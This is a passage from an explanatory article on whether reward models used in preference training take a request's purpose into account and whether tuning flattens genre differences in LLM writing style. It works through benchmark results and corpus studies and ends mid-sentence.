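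The method could still help detect a missing purpose. If several good responses to a prompt have wide ranges, the developer could have the policy ask what the text is for. Detection requires enough variety in the comparisons, though. The three win rates in the example fit equal and unequal ranges equally well, so raters would have to compare the texts with other texts to reveal the disagreement.

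### From a small bonus to a dominant style

The Borda theorem treats each prompt separately. If a reward model scored every prompt-response pair independently, a preference for neutral text learned from vague prompts would not affect its scores for prompts that state a purpose. But a real reward model uses the same weights for every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe how this sharing can distort the results. For example, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best overall fit can rank a response below one that every rater liked less. A model with a single weight for "sounds formal" would have to average over purposes even if every prompt stated one. The bonus for a neutral style can therefore carry over to prompts that clearly ask for something else.

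To see what that does to a policy, we need the ideal result of training, which the first section gave in words. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Their $\beta$ multiplies the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a larger value keeps the policy closer to that model. It is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ that Halpern and colleagues use. The argument also applies to the implicit reward models that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, because those models are trained toward the same optimum and use the same Bradley-Terry formula.

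Suppose the starting model writes 20% of its friendly notes and 90% of its handouts in a neutral style. Suppose also that the scorer gives neutral text a bonus of $2\beta$ over any other style, whatever the prompt asks for. The bonus multiplies the odds of a neutral response by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

For friendly notes, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the neutral share rises from 20% to about 65%. For handouts, the odds rise from 9 to 66.5, and the share rises from 90% to about 98.5%. The gap between the genres falls from 70 percentage points to about 34. Most of the change is in the friendly notes because the handouts had little room to become more neutral.

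| Bonus for neutral text | Neutral share of friendly notes | Neutral share of handouts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% | 70 |
| $\beta$ | 40% | 96% | 56 |
| $2\beta$ | 65% | 98.5% | 34 |
| $4\beta$ | 93% | 99.8% | 7 |
| $6\beta$ | 99% | 99.97% | 1 |

These bonuses are plausible in size. The neutral text's lead in the averaging example was 0.41 points, which is about $2\beta$ when $\beta$ is 0.2 and $4\beta$ when $\beta$ is 0.1. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that variety is often lost because the training objective favours that outcome, not because the objective was poorly optimised. They point out that with a $\beta$ of 0.001, the best policy effectively produces a single solution. So if a modest majority of raters prefer the neutral style, the policy can end up using it almost every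 time.

Their remedy raises the scores of good responses that the starting model rarely produces, so that all good responses become equally likely. This would restore variety, but the variety might not suit the purpose of each request. For example, a policy could write a third of its condolence letters in the style of a legal notice, and those letters would be useless to many of the people who asked for them.

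### Why the knowledge of genre can survive

The percentages make it look as though the policy has forgotten most of the difference between a friendly note and a handout. On another scale, it has forgotten nothing. Write $p$ for the share of neutral responses to a prompt. The *log-odds* are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a bonus $b$ changes them by simple addition:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1 - p_{\text{after}}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}} + \frac{b}{\beta}$$

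For friendly notes the log-odds go from −1.39 to 0.61, and for handouts from 2.20 to 4.20. Both rise by 2, so they remain 3.58 apart. Every bonus in the table leaves this difference unchanged, even as the gap in percentage points shrinks.

The same holds for any reward that depends only on the response. Such a reward multiplies the odds between two responses by the same amount for every prompt, so if those odds differed between prompts before training, they still differ afterwards. This remains true if the reward also includes a separate constant for each prompt, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that such constants do not affect the optimal policy. In this idealised setting, training hides the starting model's knowledge of genre without erasing it.

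A clearer prompt may then bring the friendly style back. Suppose a user asks for a friendly note and now has to specify contractions, a greeting and no bullet points, which the word "friendly" used to convey. Before training, the model would have written only 2% of such notes in a neutral style. Training with a bonus of $2\beta$ raises that share to 13%, which is still lower than the 20% that the plain request produced before training.

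The log-odds result holds only if the bonus is the same for both genres, but a purpose-blind scorer can give them different bonuses without changing its ranking. If neutral text earned $3\beta$ in friendly notes and only $\beta$ in handouts, the difference in log-odds would shrink from 3.58 to 1.58, so training would have weakened the distinction between the genres.

Experiments suggest that real training can also make it much harder to recover a style or viewpoint by prompting. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained separate copies of three language models to favour opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. The training used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with a reasonable answer for either side. They tested the copies on new questions. With neutral prompts, the copies soon chose the trained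 side almost every time. With further training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. In the runs that used preference training, a weaker penalty for drifting made them even worse at following that instruction.

A fixed bonus could produce the same failure if it were large enough, because the multiple-choice test records only which answer is more probable. But Dierking and colleagues also found that in most failures, the model could not identify which answer matched the requested side. Further training on identification questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged. This suggests that the models still had the knowledge in some form, though the extra training may have retaught part of it. The ability also lasted longer in free writing, where some copies that could no longer choose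 the other side's answer could still argue for it. These results concern values rather than styles, so they may not carry over exactly to notices and notes.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from a broader comparison. It tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions on tasks that require adapting to information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the tuned models had not simply become worse at using examples. However, instruction tuning usually combines training on example answers with preference training, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

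### When the argument fails

The argument fails most clearly when the prompt shows raters what the text is for and the scorer uses that information. A separate ranking for each purpose then replaces the average, and optimisation can strengthen the differences between genres. If neutral text lost $2\beta$ in friendly notes and gained $2\beta$ in handouts, it would make up about 3% of the notes and 98.5% of the handouts, and the gap would widen from 70 percentage points to 95.

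The compromise also has to be acceptable to most raters. If the legal-notice and friendly-note raters both put the neutral text last, its Borda count falls to 0.4 and the other two texts get 1.3 each. This could easily happen with a condolence letter, where neutral bullet points might offend more people than a letter that was too formal or too familiar. Averaging would then favour some other style, or none in particular.

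When one assumed purpose dominates, the style suited to it scores highest. With 20% of raters assuming a handout, the formal text overtakes the neutral one once more than 55% of all raters assume a legal notice. The reward model would no longer favour the neutral style, but it might still favour one style everywhere, and notes to neighbours would start to read like council notices. Raters may also like long or familiar-sounding text whatever it is for, so the bonus need not come from disagreement about purpose.

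Even a consistent bonus doesn't always bring genres closer. Suppose bullet points appear in 2% of a model's condolence letters and 10% of its complaint letters. A bonus of $2\beta$ raises these shares to 13% and 45%, so the gap grows from 8 points to 32. The gap falls below its original size only when the bonus exceeds about $6\beta$. If the two starting shares add up to 100% or more, any bonus narrows the gap. If they add up to less, as they do when a feature is rare in both genres, a small bonus widens it first.

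Weak optimisation preserves most of the starting differences. A bonus of $0.2\beta$ only reduces the gap between friendly notes and handouts from 70 points to 68. If two styles earn equal scores, the ideal policy keeps them in their original proportions, so a scorer with well-calibrated uncertainty about the purpose does little damage.

Actual training only approximates the ideal. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) notes that developers don't always include an explicit penalty for drifting, but they also rarely train until the policy stops changing, which tends to keep it near its starting point. The paper studies a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. Common answers are more likely to serve as the example, and the copy then favours responses that resemble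 it. In a toy problem with two equally good groups of answers, standard reinforcement learning with a drift penalty kept both groups, while this method settled on one however strong the penalty was. Training can therefore narrow a model's output even when the score itself doesn't favour one kind of answer.

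## Do reward models take purpose into account?

Reward models take purpose into account, but they often give it too little weight to pick the right response. On a benchmark built to test this, the best scalar model changed its preference between two responses to suit the request in somewhere between 40% and 70% of cases. Some other models did no better than a scorer that ranks the responses the same way whatever the request.

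### Swapping or removing the prompt

Changing the prompt while keeping the response the same shows how much a score depends on the response alone. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with random prompts, scores fell sharply, as the first section described. They also scored the same responses under a generic instruction such as "Write something" and estimated how much each factor contributed to the scores. Whether the response belonged to the prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response itself.

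The generic instruction also removed most of the correlation between the scores and human ratings. With the real prompts, a model's average score for the responses to a prompt correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 with their average human rating. With the generic instruction, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.15. Deleting everything before the user's last message in a conversation also changed the score of the final response, by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations.

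Xu and colleagues found almost the opposite in mathematics, where deleting the question hardly affected how well reward models picked correct solutions. They concluded that these models respond mainly to whether a solution is coherent and complete.

Both results make sense if reward models use the prompt mostly to check relevance. Once every candidate is on topic, the ranking may depend mostly on qualities a scorer can detect from the response alone. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) identifies length and an overly agreeable tone as two cues that reward models often rely on too heavily. To test whether reward models take purpose into account, we need prompts that share a topic but call for different responses.

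### A benchmark where every response is right once

Zhou and Li built such a test, RMGAP, from requests in existing datasets. For each request, language models wrote four responses in different styles. A style profile set each response's formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure on five-step scales, and any two profiles for the same request had to differ by at least eight steps in total. A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the only sensible choice.

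After filtering, the benchmark had 1,097 instances: 397 from chat, 253 from writing, 225 from mathematics and coding, and 222 from harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each instance has four responses and four matching prompts, and each prompt comes in three wordings.

The "armed robbery" example from the first section is one of these instances. Its four prompts come from the legal drafter, the organiser of the teenagers' workshop, someone who wants just the basics, and someone who wants a detailed legal analysis. All four responses define the same crime, so a scorer can't find the right one by matching the topic. Each prompt includes what the user needs, so when a scorer picks the wrong response, it is usually because it gives purpose too little weight.

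A scorer that ranks the responses the same way for every prompt gets 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-four choices right. If its order is A, B, C, D, for example, it gets three comparisons right under A's prompt, two under B's, one under C's and none under D's, or 6 out of 12. It is also 100% consistent across the three wordings, because its ranking never changes.

A scorer therefore can't raise its accuracy by always preferring long or formal text. A scorer that ranked the responses at random would be just as accurate on average, but it would produce the same ranking for all three wordings only once in 576 tries.

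This balance matters because a scorer can beat 50% on an unbalanced test without knowing the purpose. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from people with particular needs. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met those needs and one that avoided them. The scorers were given only the question and the responses, yet the best one chose correctly 75.94% of the time in one of the three subject areas. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal needs and what people generally like. Human raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against about 4.9), so a scorer could get some pairs right by picking the better all-round answer. In RMGAP, each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so favoring the better all-round answer gives no overall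 advantage.

### How blind are the models?

Zhou and Li tested 24 scorers, some of which were the same language model prompted in different ways. The table compares six of them with the two baselines.

| Scorer | Pairs right | Best of four right | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
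| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked if each response is good | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked for a mark out of 10 | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked for a mark out of 10 | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
| *Any fixed ranking* | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| *Random ranking* | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The best scorers clearly take purpose into account, but they pick the right response for only about two of every four prompts, compared with one of every four for a fixed ranking.

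We can use the pairwise figure to work out how often a scorer adapts. Take two responses, A and B, and the prompts written for them. A scorer can follow the purpose, preferring A under A's prompt and B under B's. It can reverse its preference the wrong way, choosing B under A's prompt and A under B's. Or it can prefer the same response both times, which gets one of the two comparisons right. If $g$ is the share of pairs where it follows the purpose and $w$ is the share where it reverses the wrong way, then

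$$\text{accuracy} = g + \frac{1 - g - w}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g - w}{2}$$

An accuracy of 69.97% means that $g - w$ is about 40%. If the scorer never reverses its preference the wrong way, it follows the purpose for 40% of pairs and keeps the same preference for the other 60%. At the other extreme, it follows the purpose for 70% of pairs and reverses the wrong way for 30%. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because a scorer that uses the prompt at all should seldom prefer each response under the wrong prompt. So even the best scalar model may keep the same preference when the purpose changes for about half of the pairs.

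Writing was harder than chat for 23 of the 24 scorers. The best scalar model got 67.69% of writing pairs right, compared with 73.10% of chat pairs, and its best-of-four accuracy was 45.19% for writing, compared with 56.11% for chat. Zhou and Li suggest that the writing responses, which average 1,454 tokens, may be long enough to distract the generative models from the intended style. Mathematics and coding were even harder for the scalar models, perhaps because a proof or a function leaves less room for variation in style.

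Some models showed almost no sign of using the purpose. The scalar model RM-Mistral-7B got 50.01% of pairs and 25.15% of best-of-four choices right, about what a fixed ranking or guesswork would produce. The implicit reward model from Tülu 3, an open family of language models, did only slightly better, with 55.38% of pairs, while a scalar model from the same family reached 62.68%. The implicit model's score matters because it reflects what the policy itself has learned.

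Low scores are harder to interpret for the prompted judges because RMGAP counts a tie as a wrong answer, and a judge that gives whole marks out of 10 will often give two good responses the same mark. Llama-3.1-8B got only 30% of pairs right this way, well below the fixed-ranking baseline, probably more because of ties than because it tended to choose the wrong style. Qwen2.5-7B got 43.77% of pairs right when it gave marks, 58.23% when it ranked all four responses, and 66.81% when its score was the probability that it would answer "YES" when asked whether a response was good.

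The instructions for these judges covered relevance, factuality and helpfulness, but not style, audience or occasion. The results therefore show how judges perform with a generic prompt. The judges might perform better if the prompt included fitness for purpose as a criterion.

### Sensitivity to the wrong things

The best scalar model gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 58% of the time. The wordings are supposed to express the same need, so the changes in the other 42% of cases don't show that the model takes purpose into account, even though a purpose-blind scorer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen3-235B was about as accurate when it ranked all four responses, but its ranking stayed the same only 16% of the time.

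This measure is strict because swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure even if the right one still ranks first. The paraphrase filter was also fairly loose, so some paraphrases may have changed the request slightly.

The same Skywork model looks much steadier in another test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses under three paraphrases of each prompt and found a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean that the wording had no effect on the scores. Both findings can be true if the gaps between styles are small compared with the overall range of scores, because a change in wording that barely moves a score can still reorder responses that were almost tied.

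Small gaps can still affect the policy, however, because training can amplify them, as the previous section showed.

### What RMGAP leaves open

Zhou and Li did not train policies with any of the reward models, so they can't say whether a model that scores well on RMGAP leads to writing that suits its purpose better. They cite earlier work in which reward models with higher benchmark scores did not always produce better policies. Their test also covers only English and five dimensions of style, which leave out things like the user's culture and background.

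Another limit is that language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. A response counts as correct because a model wrote the prompt to suit it and other models approved the match. People inspected a random 20% of the instances, but the paper doesn't report human accuracy on the benchmark, so we don't know how close to 100% a careful reader would get.

The armed robbery example shows how a reader might disagree with the benchmark. The intended answer for the person preparing legal documents is a two-sentence definition that cites no law. The longer, formal response sets out the elements of the crime and notes that its classification varies by jurisdiction. A lawyer could reasonably prefer that response, but a reward model that scored it higher would lose a point.

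The style profiles may also make the test harder than real requests would be. The response for the teenagers' workshop had to be casual, wordy, non-technical, highly subjective and rigorously structured. Biber's work on register, which the benchmark draws on, shows that features of real writing occur in regular combinations. A profile chosen for its distance from three others may not match any kind of text that people write. A scorer that had learned real conventions might then rate the intended response little or no higher than the others.

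But many of the prompts state the style they want. Zhou and Li told the model that wrote them to describe a situation and avoid style labels, yet the armed robbery prompts ask for a "precise, objective definition", a "conversational tone" and "no legal jargon". A scorer can check responses against these instructions without working out what a legal drafter or a group of teenagers needs. People who ask for a condolence letter rarely specify that it shouldn't have section headings, so reward models may do worse when they have to infer the style from the purpose alone.

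More context doesn't necessarily help a reward model that hasn't learned to use it. When Ma and colleagues added a user's earlier questions to the input, standard reward models became less accurate. The researchers attribute the drop to the models' training data, which consisted of prompts and responses without such histories.

### Which text is better written?

Another benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, asks which of two responses to the same request is better written. For *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026), two writing instructors outlined requests in 51 categories, from eulogies to science fiction. Twenty language models responded, and a filter removed about 15% of the responses for errors or for ignoring the request. Trained annotators marked the rest from 0 to 3. The benchmark includes pairs for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response and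 the marks differed by at least one point. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, grouped into eight broad genres.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fourteen language models used as judges averaged 53.9%, even with instructions to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model trained to reason before giving a preference, did best, with 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

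The scalar average includes four models, one of which, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics and shouldn't be expected to judge poetry well. Its English results are also identical to those of the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out AceMath and the duplicated English results raises the average to 54.9%, which is still poor.

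The 81.8% also comes from a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Two others from the RM-R1 family, built on different starting models, scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Reasoning alone isn't enough either: OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model used as a prompted judge, got only 48.1% of the English pairs right. The 81.8% shows that a reward model can learn to match these annotators' choices fairly well, but we can't tell how much of that is due to reasoning rather than the starting model and training data.

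Ying and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy varied between genres. AceMath got 18.2% of the Chinese poetry pairs right, while Skywork-Gemma got 81.8%. But nearly all the Chinese poetry results are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre seems to have only about 11 pairs, of which AceMath got two right and Skywork-Gemma nine. A scorer that guessed at random would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points on that many pairs, so much of the variation could be chance.

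English scripts provide better evidence of a real problem. On about 23 pairs, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%, three of them as low as 17.4%. Different models would be unlikely to fail together by chance. They seem to share preferences about scripts that conflict with the annotators', even though most did better than chance on English poetry. We would expect this pattern if the models applied one standard to genres that people judge by different standards, but the models might also just have learned less about scripts.

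The annotators' standard doesn't fully account for purpose either. They had separate guidelines for different genres, but on the overall scale they were to give the top mark only to creative work, and 2 out of 3 to text that was "well-structured and complete, but predictable". Readers usually want meeting minutes and product manuals to be predictable. The benchmark's "functional documents" group includes both, along with eulogies and experiment reports, so a single accuracy figure for that group combines results for very different purposes.

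Although the pairs are described as length-matched, the preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are much closer, at about 962 and 792. A preference for longer text could still have helped a model choose correctly on some pairs, so the scalar models' very poor results suggest that they don't reward length alone.

### Why the benchmarks favour different models

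RMGAP seems to favour scalar models, while WritingPreferenceBench seems to favour generative ones. This is partly because the two benchmarks test different abilities. In RMGAP, the responses stay the same while the request changes, so a scorer has to change its ranking. In WritingPreferenceBench, each pair of responses has only one request, so the preferred response never changes. A scorer that ignored the request could in principle get every pair right just by judging the quality of the writing.

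Two scalar models that appear in both benchmarks show how different these abilities are:

| Scalar model | Fitting the request (RMGAP pairs) | Choosing the better text (WritingPreferenceBench, English) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 53.1% |

RM-Mistral was the best scalar model at choosing the better text, yet it showed no ability to adapt to the request. The Skywork model was better at adapting but close to chance at telling good writing from merely competent writing. A difference in subject matter probably doesn't explain these results, because Zhou and Li took many of their writing requests from WritingPreferenceBench.

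The two benchmarks also tested different kinds of generative model. RMGAP tested mostly general language models given a short prompt, and none from the RM-R1 family. WritingPreferenceBench tested prompted models too, which did about as badly as the scalar ones. The only generative model with a large lead over the scalar models was trained specifically to judge, and it has no result on RMGAP.

Results from related models give little reason to expect the same lead in meeting a particular user's needs. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model scored between 65% and 69% across the three subject areas, while InternLM2-7B, a scalar model of the same size, scored between 66% and 75%. But neither model was given information about the user, so these scores don't show how well RM-R1 would use a purpose stated in the prompt.

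### A scorer that never sees the request

If good writing has qualities that don't depend on purpose, a scorer should be able to learn them from the text alone. The strongest evidence for this is the paragraph-only scorer of Chakrabarty and colleagues, described in the first section. Professional writers edited the AI drafts in its training data to remove problems such as clichés, redundancy and overexplained meaning.

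The test combined five existing datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments of writing quality. The paragraph-only version got 73.4% right on average, and a version also trained on direct comparisons got 74.3%. The Skywork reward model, which is much larger and had scored 93% on a standard reward-model benchmark, got 60.5%. GPT-4o got 40.9%, largely because in one dataset it preferred AI writing to human writing more than 90% of the time.

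Nine professional writers then ranked versions of 100 AI drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. They agreed with the scorer 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. The versions the scorer picked as best ranked highest on average in all three genres, although its training data contained no marketing copy. So one standard can carry over to a new genre, at least if the writers and readers of that genre also dislike clichés and padding.

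But the average of 74.3% overstates the scorer's ability. In the dataset where GPT-4o did so badly, every pair contains one human text and one AI text, and the human one is better, so commercial software for detecting AI text gets every pair right. The scorer's near-perfect result there may come partly from recognising AI prose. Without that dataset, its average falls to about 68%.

The standard is also literary. For a later experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained the scorer with 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, giving each paragraph 10 out of 10. This makes sense for comparing novelists with language models, but a product recall notice that deserved the same score would look nothing like those paragraphs.

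The scorer did worst on data from LM Arena, a site where members of the public compare chatbot answers to their own requests. It got 51.0% right there, and no system in the comparison reached 60%. Public votes are noisier than expert judgments, which probably explains some of the difficulty. But people also use the site for a much wider range of purposes than fiction, non-fiction and marketing, and a scorer that receives only the text cannot identify them.

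## Do models vary their style between genres less than people do?

Models sometimes vary their style between genres less than people do. On a standard measure of style, ChatGPT-3.5's college essays were indistinguishable from its encyclopedia entries, but rewording the request restored most of the difference. Researchers find much more consistently that models write more densely than people do, with more nouns, in nearly every genre, a shift that is easy to mistake for flattening.

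### Three ways to differ from people

Biber's first dimension, which runs from informational to involved writing, is a convenient scale. Suppose people average +35 in conversation and −15 in academic prose, and three hypothetical models write in both genres.

| Writer | Conversation | Academic prose | Gap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +35 | −15 | 50 | +10 |
| Model A | +25 | −25 | 50 | 0 |
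| Model B | +5 | −15 | 20 | −5 |
| Model C | +20 | 0 | 20 | +10 |

Model A scores ten points lower than people in both academic prose and conversation. Its style has shifted but isn't flattened, because the gap between the two genres is as wide as it is for people. Model B is flattened, because it matches people exactly in academic prose but its conversations score between personal and professional letters. Model C is also flattened, although its overall average is the same as people's.

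A simple measure of flattening is the ratio

$$F = \frac{\text{the model's gap between two genres}}{\text{people's gap between the same two genres}}$$

which is 1 for Model A and 0.4 for Models B and C. A value above 1 would mean that the model exaggerates the difference. A model has no single value of $F$, because the ratio can change with the dimension and the pair of genres.

Comparing overall averages won't detect flattening. A study that pooled the two genres would find a 10-point difference between people and Model A, which isn't flattened, and no difference between people and Model C, which is.

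Averages also don't show how much texts vary within a genre. Most human conversations might score between +10 and +60, while all of a model's score between +33 and +37. If the model's averages match people's in every genre, it is neither shifted nor flattened, but its conversations vary much less than people's do.

### A shift that most models share

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took thousands of English texts from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave each of six models about the first 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the human writer's own continuation. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. All six produced usable continuations for 8,290 texts.

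The tuned models wrote more densely than people, even when given a sample of the human style. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("The council closed the lane, *citing* a leak") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "closure") at 2.1 times the human rate. A classifier given only counts of Biber's features identified which of seven sources, the six models and people, had produced a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It misclassified only 4.2% of model texts as human.

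These figures pool the genres, so they show an overall shift in style but not whether models vary less between genres than people do. Suppose people use 30 nominalisations per thousand words in academic prose and 10 in conversation, for an average of 20. A model that averages 40 uses them at twice the human rate. Its rates in the two genres could be 60 and 20, which would double the gap between them, 50 and 30, which would preserve it, or 40 and 40, which would remove it.

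The models' vocabulary is a better hint of flattening. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Fiction was only one of the six genres, so the word probably appeared often outside fiction. Reinhart and colleagues point out that people also use words like this but avoid them in certain genres.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) ran a similar test on 16 models from five companies, in English and Czech. Their companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), describes the source texts, 500 in British English and 676 in Czech, from a wide range of genres. Again each model continued a text from its first 500 words. The researchers scored the English continuations on Biber's six dimensions and the Czech ones on eight dimensions from earlier work on Czech.

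A human text doesn't keep exactly the same style from one half to the other, so they used that natural variation as a yardstick. A model's score on dimension $d$ is

$$b_d = \frac{\text{average difference between the human and model continuations}}{\text{standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts}}$$

In English, most models differed from people in the same ways. Their writing was more informational and less abstract, and it referred to things more explicitly, relying less on words such as "here" and "yesterday". But their texts were about as narrative as people's.

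The shifts were much larger in Czech, where the best model was about as far from people as the worst models were in English. The scoring method exaggerates this contrast because the Czech test had more texts, which makes the standard error smaller, and more dimensions over which differences could add up. Together these would inflate the Czech figures by about a third, which is probably too little to explain the contrast.

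Opposite shifts cancel out in the scores $b_d$, as they do in any average. Model C would get a score near zero, because its conversations are too informational by as much as its academic prose is too involved. Milička and colleagues had to plot the texts individually to find out whether the genres had moved closer together.

### What tuning changes

In both studies, base models wrote more like people than tuned models did. In Reinhart and colleagues' tests, the Llama 3 base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions departed from those rates in many of the same ways as GPT-4o. A simple classifier could tell a base model's texts from people's only about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. The 70-billion-parameter versions showed generally the same patterns as the 8-billion-parameter ones. Developers don't publish the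 details of their tuning, so the researchers couldn't say which part of it caused the differences.

In the 16-model study, the model that came closest to human English was also a base model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. On average, its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as one half of a human text differs from the other. The researchers couldn't make the same comparison in Czech, because no true base model wrote usable Czech.

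When they plotted the texts individually, they found three different patterns.

The tuned version of Llama 3.1 came closest to flattening genres. Some of its texts, though of different kinds, clustered around −30 on the first dimension, regardless of where the base model had placed them. This score is far more informational than typical academic prose. Milička and colleagues describe these texts as cases where the model failed completely, so they may not reflect how it usually writes.

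Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version that simply continues a text, and found that the two differed mainly in fiction. The chat version's humour, mystery, romance and general fiction had moved on the first two dimensions, while its journalism and academic writing had stayed about where they were. The researchers write that fiction, which already sat at the opposite pole from informational writing, became "even more skewed". This suggests that it moved further away, whereas flattening would have brought it closer to the other genres. The comparison is weaker evidence about tuning than it seems, because the version that continues text was itself instruction-tuned, as the researchers note in their description of the corpora.

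The remaining pattern is an even shift, like Model A's. The older base model davinci-002 differed from people on three dimensions, but by similar amounts in different genres. The chat version of GPT-3.5 shifted a lot, but fairly evenly across genres, when the researchers replaced their short instruction with the long one OpenAI used in ChatGPT, which tells the model that it is ChatGPT. So an assistant persona can change a model's style a great deal without bringing genres closer together.

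### Do the genres move closer together?

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, tested this directly with ChatGPT-3.5. They collected 50 argumentative essays by college students and the openings of 50 Wikipedia entries, then had ChatGPT write on the same topics. They worded the requests in two ways:

- **Plain wording:** "Write a college argumentative essay on" the topic, or "Write a Wikipedia article on" it.
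- **Role wording:** "Pretend to be a college student and write a 1,000-word essay on" the topic, or "Write a 1,000-word encyclopedia page on" it.

They counted 27 very common function words, such as "the", "that" and "not". These words are useful for comparing styles because their use depends little on a text's topic. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce the counts to two dimensions.

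Dentella and colleagues compared essays with entries using a rank-based test. Dividing the test statistic by the number of essay-entry pairs (2,500) gives the chance that a random essay and a random entry fall in the usual order on a dimension. If that chance is 50%, the two genres are indistinguishable on that dimension.

| Writer | Main dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 92–94% |
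| ChatGPT, plain wording | 93% | about 60% |
| ChatGPT, role wording | 52% | 60% |

On the main dimension, the answer depends almost entirely on the wording. With the role wording, ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries were indistinguishable. With the plain wording, ChatGPT behaved much like Model A. Its essays scored about the same as human encyclopedia entries, and its encyclopedia entries were even more extreme, so both genres had shifted but remained well apart. On the second dimension, the genres overlapped heavily with either wording.

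These percentages depend on both the spread within each genre and the gap between genres. If people's genres are 50 points apart with a standard deviation of 15, and a model's are 20 points apart with a standard deviation of 6, both pairs are equally easy to separate. So a model could be flattened and still get 98%. But the low figures here must reflect smaller gaps between genres, because differences in spread can't explain them. With the role wording, ChatGPT's texts were less spread out than people's on the main dimension, which should have made the genres easier to separate. On the second dimension they were about 30% more spread out, but that alone would lower the figure only from 92% to about 86%, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores.

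The researchers also scored the role-wording texts on grammatical features, using Biber's method to derive three new dimensions. On information density, ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries both resembled human encyclopedia entries, while the students' essays were much less dense, so ChatGPT varied less between genres than people did. On another dimension, ChatGPT's texts differed from people's, but the two genres hardly differed from each other for either, so ChatGPT's style was shifted without being flattened.

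The study covers only one model and two genres. The two wordings also differ in several ways, including the role and the requested length, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The model also had to infer how an essay should differ from an encyclopedia page. Dentella and colleagues suggest that a model would adapt more easily to a more clearly defined kind of writing, such as rap lyrics with the slang supplied.

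*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) has a broader scope, covering seven open models and five registers. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The registers were conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, stories from an online forum, and BBC news.

The researchers object to tests that ask a model to continue a human text, because the model can copy the style from the sample. Their prompts described the situation instead. A prompt for a conversation, for example, gave the speakers' ages, occupations and relationship, and the topics they discussed. This is closer to how people use language models, and it should be a better test of whether a model can infer a suitable style.

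To compare models with people, the researchers counted Biber's 67 features in 600 texts per register from each source. They then calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between two collections of texts:

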